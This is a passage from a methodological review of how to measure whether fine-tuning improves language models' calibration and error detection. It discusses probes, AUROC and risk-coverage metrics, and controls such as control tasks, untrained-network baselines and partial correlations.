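For the two smaller models, the probe beat verbal confidence on all seven datasets with no change to the models' weights. If a team had tuned Qwen3-8B and compared a probe on the tuned model with the original model's verbal confidence, it could have reported a Brier score about two thirds lower even if the tuning had no effect.

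Most of that lead comes from calibration rather than better error detection. Recalibrating verbal confidence on the same labelled questions the probe used removed 78% of the probe's lead for Olmo and 87% for Qwen3. On the factual dataset SimpleQA, for example, Olmo gets only about 2% of questions right, so learning to state a very low confidence every time is nearly as good as knowing which answers are wrong. The original verbal confidence scored 0.274 there, the recalibrated version scored 0.014, and the probe scored 0.013.

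The pattern reversed for the largest model, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its verbal confidence beat the probe on five of the seven datasets without recalibration, and with recalibration it won six and tied one. Frozen probes are therefore not always the better readout, and assuming they are could lead researchers to underestimate how informative the starting checkpoint's verbal confidence already is.

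The probes also did not transfer reliably to other kinds of question. An Olmo probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.110 on that dataset, but one trained on school mathematics scored 0.292 on it, worse than the 0.275 expected from random numbers. Yang and colleagues found that probes transferred reasonably well within a domain, but not consistently between domains. A probe therefore shows that information is available for the kind of question it was trained on.

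### Willingness to answer

A model that declines to answer, or answers in a format the scoring program can't read, usually gets a low score. Tuning often fixes this within a few steps, and the score rises even if the model has learned nothing about the task.

The clearest case comes from a related problem, spotting security flaws in code. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, collected 417 flaws from the Linux kernel, each with the vulnerable code and its patched version, and asked models whether each sample was vulnerable. Half the samples are vulnerable, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A missing verdict counts as wrong.

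The untuned Qwen3-4B gave a verdict on only 36.9% of the older samples, and its accuracy was 14.3%. The researchers tuned it separately on five vulnerability datasets. Four of the tuned versions gave verdicts on more than 91% of the samples, and the fifth on 80.3%. Accuracy rose to between 41.7% and 49.7%. The gains ranged from 27.5 to 41.5 percentage points across the older and newer samples.

Random guessing that always gave a verdict would have gained 35.7 points on the older samples, more than any of the five tuned versions did. On flaws from 2025, the best version reached 51.0%. The version tuned on the Devign dataset flagged 1% of the vulnerable samples and cleared 92% of the patched ones, so it had essentially learned to answer "safe".

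The other two models in the study showed little or no reluctance before tuning, and tuning left them roughly level or made them worse. Zibaeirad and Vieira list the untuned DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters, but the version they tuned had 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1's reported drop may therefore reflect the change of model as well as the tuning.

The same problem can arise when researchers measure confidence. If many of the starting checkpoint's replies contain no readable number, both simple ways of handling them distort the comparison. Counting them as failures lowers the "before" score because of formatting. Dropping them, as Yax and colleagues did, means the "before" and "after" scores cover different sets of questions. Reporting the share of readable replies, and scoring both models only on questions that both answered readably, would remove most of the ambiguity.

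### Chat format

Post-trained models are designed to take input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, so a comparison between a base model and its post-trained version usually changes both the weights and the template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these two changes for six models by testing each base model in plain text and its instruction-tuned version both in plain text and with the template.

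On MMLU, instruction tuning added 13.1 percentage points to the average calibration error, and the chat template added another 2.7. The split varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rose from 6.6% to 11.8% with tuning and then to 16.7% with the template, so the two contributed about equally. The study didn't test base models with a chat template, so the 2.7 points are the template's effect on tuned models, and its effect on base models could be different.

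The template's effect also depends on how confidence is measured. The figures above use the probabilities of the answer letters. When the researchers instead asked each model whether an answer was correct and used the probability of "true", adding the template reduced the calibration error in three of the six models and increased it in the other three.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answers to the same questions, sometimes as the assistant's earlier reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 when measured by a stated percentage and 27 when measured by phrases such as "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with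 differences of 8 to 22 points.

Moving the answer into the user's message, with no training, reduced average calibration error on MMLU by 10 to 26 points, depending on the readout. That is as large as many gains that papers attribute to fine-tuning. A study that placed the answer in the assistant's turn before tuning and in the user's turn afterwards could report a substantial improvement from the change of layout alone. Although calibration improved, confidence in right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily, so there is little sign that the new layout helps a model tell them apart.

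### The choice of starting model

Even when the readout, prompt and questions stay fixed, the measured gain depends on which model researchers chose as the "before". Post-training often damages calibration, so fine-tuning a post-trained model may just undo that damage.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, the researchers chose four preference-optimised models that were notably badly calibrated and fine-tuned each one on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. On held-out questions from the same datasets, calibration error fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%.

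Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found calibration errors of 4.0% to 10.3% for their six base models on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but the repaired models ended up about as well calibrated as models are before post-training. The before and after scores alone therefore don't show that the 3,000 questions taught the models to judge their own certainty.

The same paper includes a baseline called temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The model still chooses the same answers, so any improvement comes from correcting its overall level of confidence.

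| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | Share of the gain from scaling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 48% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 79% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 89% |

For three of the four models, temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, achieved at least 79% of the calibration gain from fine-tuning. On a dataset that the fine-tuning had not covered, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for Vicuna and about equally well for the Llama model, but fine-tuning did much better for the other two. Fine-tuning therefore improved those two models in a way that a uniform correction could not, although the calibration scores alone don't show whether it improved their ranking of right and wrong answers.

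The right "before" depends on the claim. A company that wants to improve its chatbot should compare the tuned version with the chatbot it already has, because restoring a lost ability helps users as much as adding a new one. Showing that fine-tuning created an error signal also requires the base model's score, or at least the score from before the training stage that damaged the signal. Outsiders often can't get these scores because many developers release only the final model.

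## Comparing models that make different errors

Comparing a model before and after tuning can mislead even when the starting checkpoint is right and the readout, prompt and questions are fixed. Tuning can change which questions the model gets wrong, and an error signal's score depends on which errors it has to detect.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that AUROCs for error detection are not directly comparable between image classifiers. To compute this AUROC, a researcher labels each of a model's answers right or wrong and checks how well the confidence scores separate the two groups. Classifiers that make different errors on the same images therefore get different labels, and one set may be much easier to separate than the other. Ashukha and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as spotting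 images from an unfamiliar source, where each image has the same label for every model.

### An example with 40 errors

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. On 30 of these errors, its confidence is usually lower than on its right answers, and the AUROC for separating them from the right answers is 0.95. On the other 10, its confidence is as high as on its right answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. The overall AUROC is the average weighted by the number of errors, (30 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.5)/40 ≈ 0.84.

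Tuning then teaches the model the answers to the 30 questions it hesitated on, and it now gives them as confidently as its other right answers. Accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The model is as confident in its 10 remaining errors as in its right answers, so AUROC falls to 0.5. Reporting only the two AUROCs would suggest that tuning had destroyed the signal, although the model makes a quarter as many mistakes and its confidence in the remaining ones has not changed.

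AUROC falls more if the model learns the 30 answers but its error scores for them stay high. A third of its right answers then have high error scores, and AUROC drops to about 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

AUROC can also rise when the signal hasn't changed. If tuning fixes the 10 confident errors and leaves the 30 hesitant ones, AUROC goes from 0.84 to 0.95. It can even rise when a model gets worse. A model whose only errors are the 10 confident ones has an AUROC of 0.5. If it then makes 30 hesitant errors on questions it used to answer correctly, its AUROC rises to 0.84.

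The same arithmetic can roughly check Park and colleagues' AUROC gain from 0.601 to about 0.75, which came as the error rate fell from 64% to 49%. Suppose tuning only removed errors, and the corrected answers got scores like those of other right answers. To explain the whole gain, the removed errors would need an AUROC of about 0.11, meaning the model had been far more confident in them than in its right answers. That seems implausible, so the signal probably improved too.

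Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare the AUROCs of 523 image classifiers and argue that AUROC effectively normalises differences in accuracy. They are right that a model with the same confidence in every answer scores 0.5 whether its accuracy is 20% or 80%. This makes AUROC useful for choosing a model whose confidence separates its own right and wrong answers. But AUROC still depends on which errors a model makes, so it can't show that training improved the signal.

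### Errors that a model repeats

Real models make many confident errors like the 10 in the example. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The study counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors is therefore hard to detect.

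Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector on each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Of the three methods that needed no training, the sampling method was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones, where the samples agree by definition. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets.

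Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on a second model, which read the first model's answers, raised the score from the first probe's 0.79 in the table to 0.87. The second model therefore supplied information that the probe could not get from the first.

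### Scoring the same answers

Let AUROC(i, j) measure how well model i's signal detects errors in model j's answers, where 0 is the starting checkpoint and 1 is the tuned model. Papers usually report AUROC(1, 1) − AUROC(0, 0), which reflects changes in both the signal and the answers.

One remedy is to fix a set of answers, usually the starting checkpoint's, and compare AUROC(1, 0) with AUROC(0, 0). Yax and colleagues kept the answers fixed in this way. When the tuned model's answers change, both models can judge the same written answers, for example by saying whether each one is correct. The tuned model then judges answers it might no longer give, and it may catch an old mistake only because it has learned the right answer. The answers also have to be presented the same way to both models, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their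 own.

Crossed scoring fills in all four combinations. In the 40-error example, suppose the signal is a judgement about the question, such as "can you answer this correctly?":

| Source of the signal | Starting checkpoint's answers | Tuned model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Tuned model | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tuning seems to have made the signal worse by 0.34 when measured on the starting checkpoint's answers, but better by 0.15 when measured on the tuned model's answers. Both differences come from the 30 questions the model learned. The starting checkpoint has low confidence on these questions and the tuned model does not, and each model's confidence matches whether its own answers are correct.

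A cleaner comparison uses only the 70 questions on which the model was right both times or wrong both times. Both signals have an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions, correctly showing no change. But only 10 of these answers are wrong, so the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.10. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of hallucination detectors on small models, also had few examples of one class. Its two models answered only 5 and 12 of 200 trivia questions correctly, and the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC ranged from 0.13 to 0.36 in width.

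Crossed scoring also helps show whether a signal is about the model or just about the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On full test sets, the other models' activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. One likely reason is that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that recognises hard questions can predict most of another model's errors.

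Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the models disagreed. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the other model's result and reverse it. In this test, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on mathematics. Questions on which models disagree are unusually hard to predict, so this advantage may not hold for ordinary questions.

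### Matching accuracy and coverage

Matching the two models' accuracy has little effect on AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of right to wrong answers. In the example, discarding 75 of the tuned model's 90 right answers at random would bring its accuracy back to 60%, but its expected AUROC would still be 0.5.

Matching does help with metrics that depend on this ratio. One is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures the share of flagged answers that are wrong as the detector flags more answers. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that this area can rise because detection improves or because the model makes more errors. A random detector would score 0.40 on the example model before tuning and 0.10 afterwards.

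Risk–coverage curves take a more practical approach. The system answers only when its confidence is above some threshold, and two quantities describe the result:

coverage = answers given / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

A curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Before tuning, if the example model declined exactly the 30 questions it would answer hesitantly and wrongly, 10 of its 70 answers would be wrong, a risk of 14%. After tuning, it can answer all 100 questions at a risk of 10%, so the tuned model is more useful despite its lower AUROC. Comparing risk at the same coverage also helps when tuning makes a model answer questions it used to decline, as in the vulnerability study.

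These curves can cross. Galil and colleagues found that the classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM but could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM could exceed 95% whenever it answered fewer than half the questions. Researchers often reduce a curve to the area under it, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that the area under the accuracy-coverage curve favours models that are accurate when they answer everything.

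Subtracting the best possible area for a model's accuracy doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy on the score. Galil and colleagues calculate this score for two models that give every answer the same confidence, and so can't rank their answers. The model with 20% accuracy gets 0.318 and the one with 80% accuracy gets 0.178, where lower is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, also object that the usual area gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. They divide the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, and take the area under that curve instead. For accuracy a, the new area (AUGRC) is

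AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This is half the chance that, of two randomly drawn answers, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. Lower is better. For the example model:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 0.84 | 0.119 |
| After fixing the 30 hesitant errors | 90% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| After fixing the 10 confident errors | 70% | 0.95 | 0.056 |

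Both kinds of tuning more than halve AUGRC, and fixing 10 confident errors lowers it almost as much as fixing 30 hesitant ones. AUGRC is therefore a good way to compare whole systems. But because it combines accuracy and ranking in one number, an improvement doesn't show whether the signal got better.

### Metacognitive efficiency

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare people's confidence on easy and hard tasks. Their standard solution applies to tasks with two possible responses, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied it to language models. Skill at the task is

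d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that calls 84% of positive sentences positive, and 16% of negative ones, has a d′ of about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′/d′, so a meta-d′ of 1.5 would give this model an efficiency of 0.75.

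Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks of this kind. Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC closely followed skill at the task, with a rank correlation of 0.9, and sometimes ranked results in the opposite order from efficiency. For example, Mistral had a higher efficiency but a lower AUROC when telling spoken sentences from written ones than DeepSeek had when judging sentiment.

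Research on people supports the correction but also shows its weaknesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures and found that AUROC rose strongly as tasks got easier. Efficiency fell slightly, so it overcorrects a little. Its reliability between days was also only 0.42, even with 400 trials per person.

The correction assumes that errors come from noisy evidence, so that better evidence brings both higher accuracy and more informative confidence. Errors that come from confident false beliefs violate this assumption. If the 100 questions in the example had two options each, tuning would raise d′ but lower meta-d′ to 0, so efficiency would make the improved model look even worse.

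For open-ended questions the ratio isn't well defined at all. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that there is no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. If a researcher uses right and wrong answers as the two options, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same data and their ratio is always close to 1. Cacioli uses a different measure:

efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

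This measure is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence score removes. It works for any type of question, but it ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order as AUROC.

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. Much of that pattern came from the automatic grader, which often marked correct answers wrong when they were part of a longer sentence. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli corrected the grading, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness went from −1.00 to −0.80 on one dataset and to 0 on the other. Tuning often changes the length of a model's answers, so a grader like this could create a false gain in error detection or hide a real one.

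### General ability as a rival cause

A rising safety score may also just reflect a more capable model. To test this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined chat models' results on twelve ability tests into one capability score and calculated its rank correlation with scores on existing safety benchmarks. The correlation for TruthfulQA was 81.2%, higher than the 67.5% average between pairs of ability tests.

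On MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure similar to expected calibration error. Ren and colleagues therefore consider the Brier score misleading for comparing models, though it can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, as Yang and colleagues did. Correlations across models can't show what caused the gain in a particular training run, but they are a good reason to measure ability alongside error detection.

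Outsiders often can't make this check for commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the reports included calibration, though all gave results on dozens of ability and safety benchmarks.

*Masked by Consensus* found that probes on Gemma's activations were the best outside predictors of other models' errors in seven of nine factual comparisons. Gemma's apparent advantage at predicting its own errors could therefore come from better representations in general, and the same could be true of a tuned model. A more specific test is to compare how much the tuned model's signal improves on its own errors and on other models' errors. If it improves as much on other models' errors, the model has most likely become better at recognizing which questions are hard.

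## Controls for probes on untuned models

A frozen probe that detects the starting checkpoint's errors does not by itself prove that the signal was there before fine-tuning, because the probe may have learned features of the questions from its labels rather than features of the model.

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions on medieval history and arithmetic, and gets 80% of the history and 20% of the arithmetic wrong. A probe that can only tell the two topics apart gives every history answer a high error score and every arithmetic answer a low one. If we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, the wrong answer has the higher score 64% of the time and the two tie 32% of the time, so AUROC, which counts ties as half, is 0.80. The starting checkpoint represented the topic, but the link between history and failure came from the labels. Anyone with the questions and the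 grades could have learned that link without looking at the model's activations, and a model fine-tuned on the same labels could have learned it too.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activations, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so a probe that predicts them has recognised the word and memorised its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

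selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look the same when judged only on the real task, but the control task shows that the large one could have reached much of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang also found that training on fewer sentences improved selectivity on this task, while dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve it.

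Probes can also memorise more easily from some activations than from others. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A small difference in accuracy between probes on a starting checkpoint and on a tuned model could arise in the same way.

One way to adapt the control to error detection is to shuffle the right and wrong labels across questions. Any probe should then score about 0.5 on new questions, because a random label on one question doesn't help predict the label on another. This detects leaks between the training and test sets, but not topic learning. A closer equivalent would give each topic, or each person named in the questions, a random label and use that label for every question about that topic or person. A probe that does well on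 this control can learn a separate arbitrary rule for each topic, which is how the probe in the history example reached 0.80.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the reasoning behind control tasks. They treat a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, so the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate, however complex it is. They see no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to predict it.

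This is right about mutual information but not about usable information, which depends on the probe. Their alternative control is useful either way. It applies a function c that throws away part of the representation R, and measures how much information about the label T is lost:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Pimentel and colleagues let c keep only the identity of the word. For parts of speech, the activations of BERT, another early language model, then gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. For error detection, c could keep only the topic, and the gain in the history example would then be zero despite an AUROC of 0.80.

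### Description length

Control tasks require the researcher to choose a probe size. Voita and Titov avoid this by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their simpler version, the online code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels with no prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have gone across:

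L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | their activations)

Suppose we want to send labels marking 1,000 answers as right or wrong. Without a probe, this takes 1 bit per label, or 1,000 bits in total. One probe needs 100 labels before it can reduce this to 0.6 bits per label, and another needs 500. The first code takes 100 + 900 × 0.6 = 640 bits and the second takes 500 + 500 × 0.6 = 800. Both probes reach the same rate, so their final AUROC could be the same, but the first signal was much easier to find. If errors are rare, the baseline should be lower than 1,000 bits. With a 30% error rate, knowing only that rate is enough to send each label in 0.88 bits on average.

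Voita and Titov tested the measure on the same part-of-speech tasks. In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the code was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits). Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, and code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

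Description length therefore exposes a signal that a probe finds only with high capacity or many labels, but not a simple shortcut. A probe can learn a rule like "the model gets history questions wrong" from a few dozen labels, so the rule gets a short code and looks like a strong signal in the starting checkpoint.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI, where probes and other methods find plausible structure in neural networks with random weights.

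The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher fits the probe to the trained network and records its score, then resets the weights at random B times and fits the same kind of probe to each untrained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. Even 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

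The researchers compared BERT with 100 untrained networks, using a linear probe to predict whether each of 1,000 film reviews was positive. Probes on every BERT layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the untrained networks, although the later layers tended to score higher. When the task was predicting parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the untrained networks.

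Another experiment tested a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers averaged the activations that Pythia-160M, a small open model, produced for each place name, and used them to predict latitude and longitude. Here the null networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and only the layers above them were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null. So training the layers above the embeddings improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

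Probes on untrained networks do well because these networks still give each word its own vector. A probe on the average of those vectors works roughly like a word count, and words such as "dynasty" can be enough to identify a history question. An untrained network cannot answer questions, so to run this control on an error probe, the researcher keeps the trained model's answers and their labels and passes only the text through the untrained network.

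#### A full design from brain recordings

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) applies such controls throughout. Its models are networks pretrained on EEG, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, rather than language models, so the design is relevant here but the sizes of the effects are not.

The researchers tested six pretrained models, including one of their own, and paired each with an untrained model of the same architecture. They also fitted a simple baseline on the power in five frequency bands, and used validation data rather than test scores to choose which layer to probe.

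Choosing the layer by its test score inflated the best probe score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, it made an intermediate layer look better than the output layer when it wasn't. Three of the six pretrained models did no better than their untrained twins on sleep staging, and three did no better on emotion recognition. The frequency baseline beat all six on emotion recognition. One untrained twin per model was not enough, because two random draws of the same twin differed by 0.030 on average and once by 0.115.

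Jeon and colleagues then fine-tuned every model and its twin on five benchmarks, with five random seeds each. They defined the gain as the pretrained model's score after fine-tuning minus the twin's. The mean gain was positive in 23 of the 30 model-benchmark pairs, but only 5 of those gains exceeded twice their standard deviation across seeds. One pair showed a clear loss of 0.290. In another, a single seed gave a loss of 0.060, while the average over five seeds was a gain of 0.059.

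If pretraining made no difference and the pairs were independent, 23 or more positive gains would occur about 0.3% of the time, so pretraining probably helped on average. But the data can't establish a gain for most individual pairs. Fine-tuning one language model once, on one dataset, is like testing a single pair with a single seed.

#### Why an untrained network is a weak null

An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) probed for grammatical features such as case and tense in 247 tasks across 42 languages. Accuracy was 90.4% for the trained model, 73.5% with trained embeddings and random layers, 67.0% with everything random, and 41.0% for always guessing the most common label. Shuffling the words or hiding the context changed the random networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point,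 so the probes on those networks were relying on word identity. Acs and colleagues therefore stopped using random networks as baselines.

I would still run the control on an error probe, since word identity is one of the shortcuts to rule out. But passing it shows only that pretraining produced features that help predict errors. Those features could encode properties of the question rather than the model's own reliability.

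*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also calls its test a low bar and lists alternatives: resetting only some of the layers, using a partly trained checkpoint, shuffling the labels, or applying a random rotation to the activations. These controls test different claims. A random rotation, for instance, would test a claim about individual neurons, but it is nearly useless against a linear probe because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

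The most promising stronger null for error probes preserves the shortcuts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from a study of word categories in Pythia-160M. One control is a probe that sees only simple features of each token, such as its frequency and length. Another shuffles the category labels only among tokens that match on those features. The equivalent for errors would shuffle the right and wrong labels among questions of the same topic and length. In the history example, the topic probe would still score 0.80 on the shuffled labels, and the real probe would have to beat that.

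### Cheaper predictors of error

A more direct approach is to measure the shortcuts and see what the activations add. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small Qwen3 models to write the conclusion of a logical argument and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the answer's text, such as its length, format and completeness. For the four-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their errors were visible in the text. Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe.

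Grading answers by keyword overlap, instead of using two strong language models as judges, also made Villuri and colleagues' probes look better than they were. Keyword overlap depends on the wording of the answer, so any activations that reflect the wording help predict the grade. The inflated performance persisted even when the probes were tested on new kinds of argument.

The next experiment removed these cues by giving the model a finished conclusion and asking whether it followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each contained one edit that made them invalid. The smallest model answered yes every time, so its errors were exactly the 600 invalid conclusions. A probe reached 0.962 on logical structures absent from its training data.

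That still didn't show that the model was checking the logic, since an invalid conclusion might just sound odd. With the premises deleted from the prompt, a probe scored 0.817 overall. It scored 0.933 on conclusions made invalid by adding a negation, but only 0.592 on conclusions in which two parties had swapped roles, where the probe with premises scored 0.915. The signal therefore included a check against the premises, but the overall figure also reflected how plausible the conclusions sounded.

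Papers on probes often leave out another simple predictor, the model's own output. In the same experiment, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without a probe or labels. The probe on the activations added 0.076 to this in the smallest model and only 0.008 in the one with eight billion parameters. The smallest model always answered "yes" because its threshold was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, about as much as putting four worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning that only shifted the threshold could therefore produce a gain of 31 percentage points.

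#### Partial correlations and the Delegate Game

Researchers can also control for difficulty statistically. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this for a game in which a model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions. If a model can detect its own uncertainty, it should hand over the questions it got wrong in a separate test. But it might also hand over questions that just look hard.

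The partial correlation between two quantities x and y, controlling for a third quantity z, is

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose handing over a question has a correlation of 0.40 with being wrong, and a difficulty rating has a correlation of 0.60 with handing over and 0.50 with being wrong. Controlling for difficulty reduces the correlation between handing over and being wrong to (0.40 − 0.30)/√(0.64 × 0.75) ≈ 0.14, so most of the apparent self-knowledge in this example is knowledge of which questions look hard.

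Ackerman controlled for the question's subject, the type of answer, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, a human difficulty rating. For models that reveal their answer probabilities, he also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models from 2024 and 2025 and four question sets, the partial correlation between a model's decisions and its correctness never exceeded 0.3. The partial correlation between a model's decisions and the spread of its answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This second measure doesn't penalise a model for acting sensibly on confidence that turns out to be wrong.

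Models' decisions to hand over a question often followed surface cues at least as closely as the models' own uncertainty. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted handing over were associated with better performance, so in those cases the models were handing over questions they were relatively good at.

The method removes only the linear effect of cues that the researcher has measured, so some shortcuts may remain, as Ackerman acknowledges. Controlling for a model's guess about what other people know could also remove some of the signal under test, because that guess may partly reflect the model's own confidence.

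#### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for difficulty without measuring it, because both answers share it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for probes that read a model's activations while it is still reasoning. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty as well as length and the probabilities of the generated tokens, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. This control doesn't work for probes that read only the question, because the activations are identical for both answers.

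### Another model's activations

Ashuach and colleagues compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's activations. The second kind is a much harder baseline to beat than probes on an untrained network, because the other model has also learned which topics are obscure. One of the other models was an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search and does not write answers. On mathematics, probes on its activations were as good at predicting the answering models' errors as probes on those models' own activations. On factual questions, they were only slightly worse.

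The 5% advantage that they found for a model's own activations, on factual questions where models disagreed, is easy to overestimate. It is not a difference in AUROC but a share of the remaining room for improvement:

gap closed = (AUROC of own probe − AUROC of best other probe) / (1 − AUROC of best other probe)

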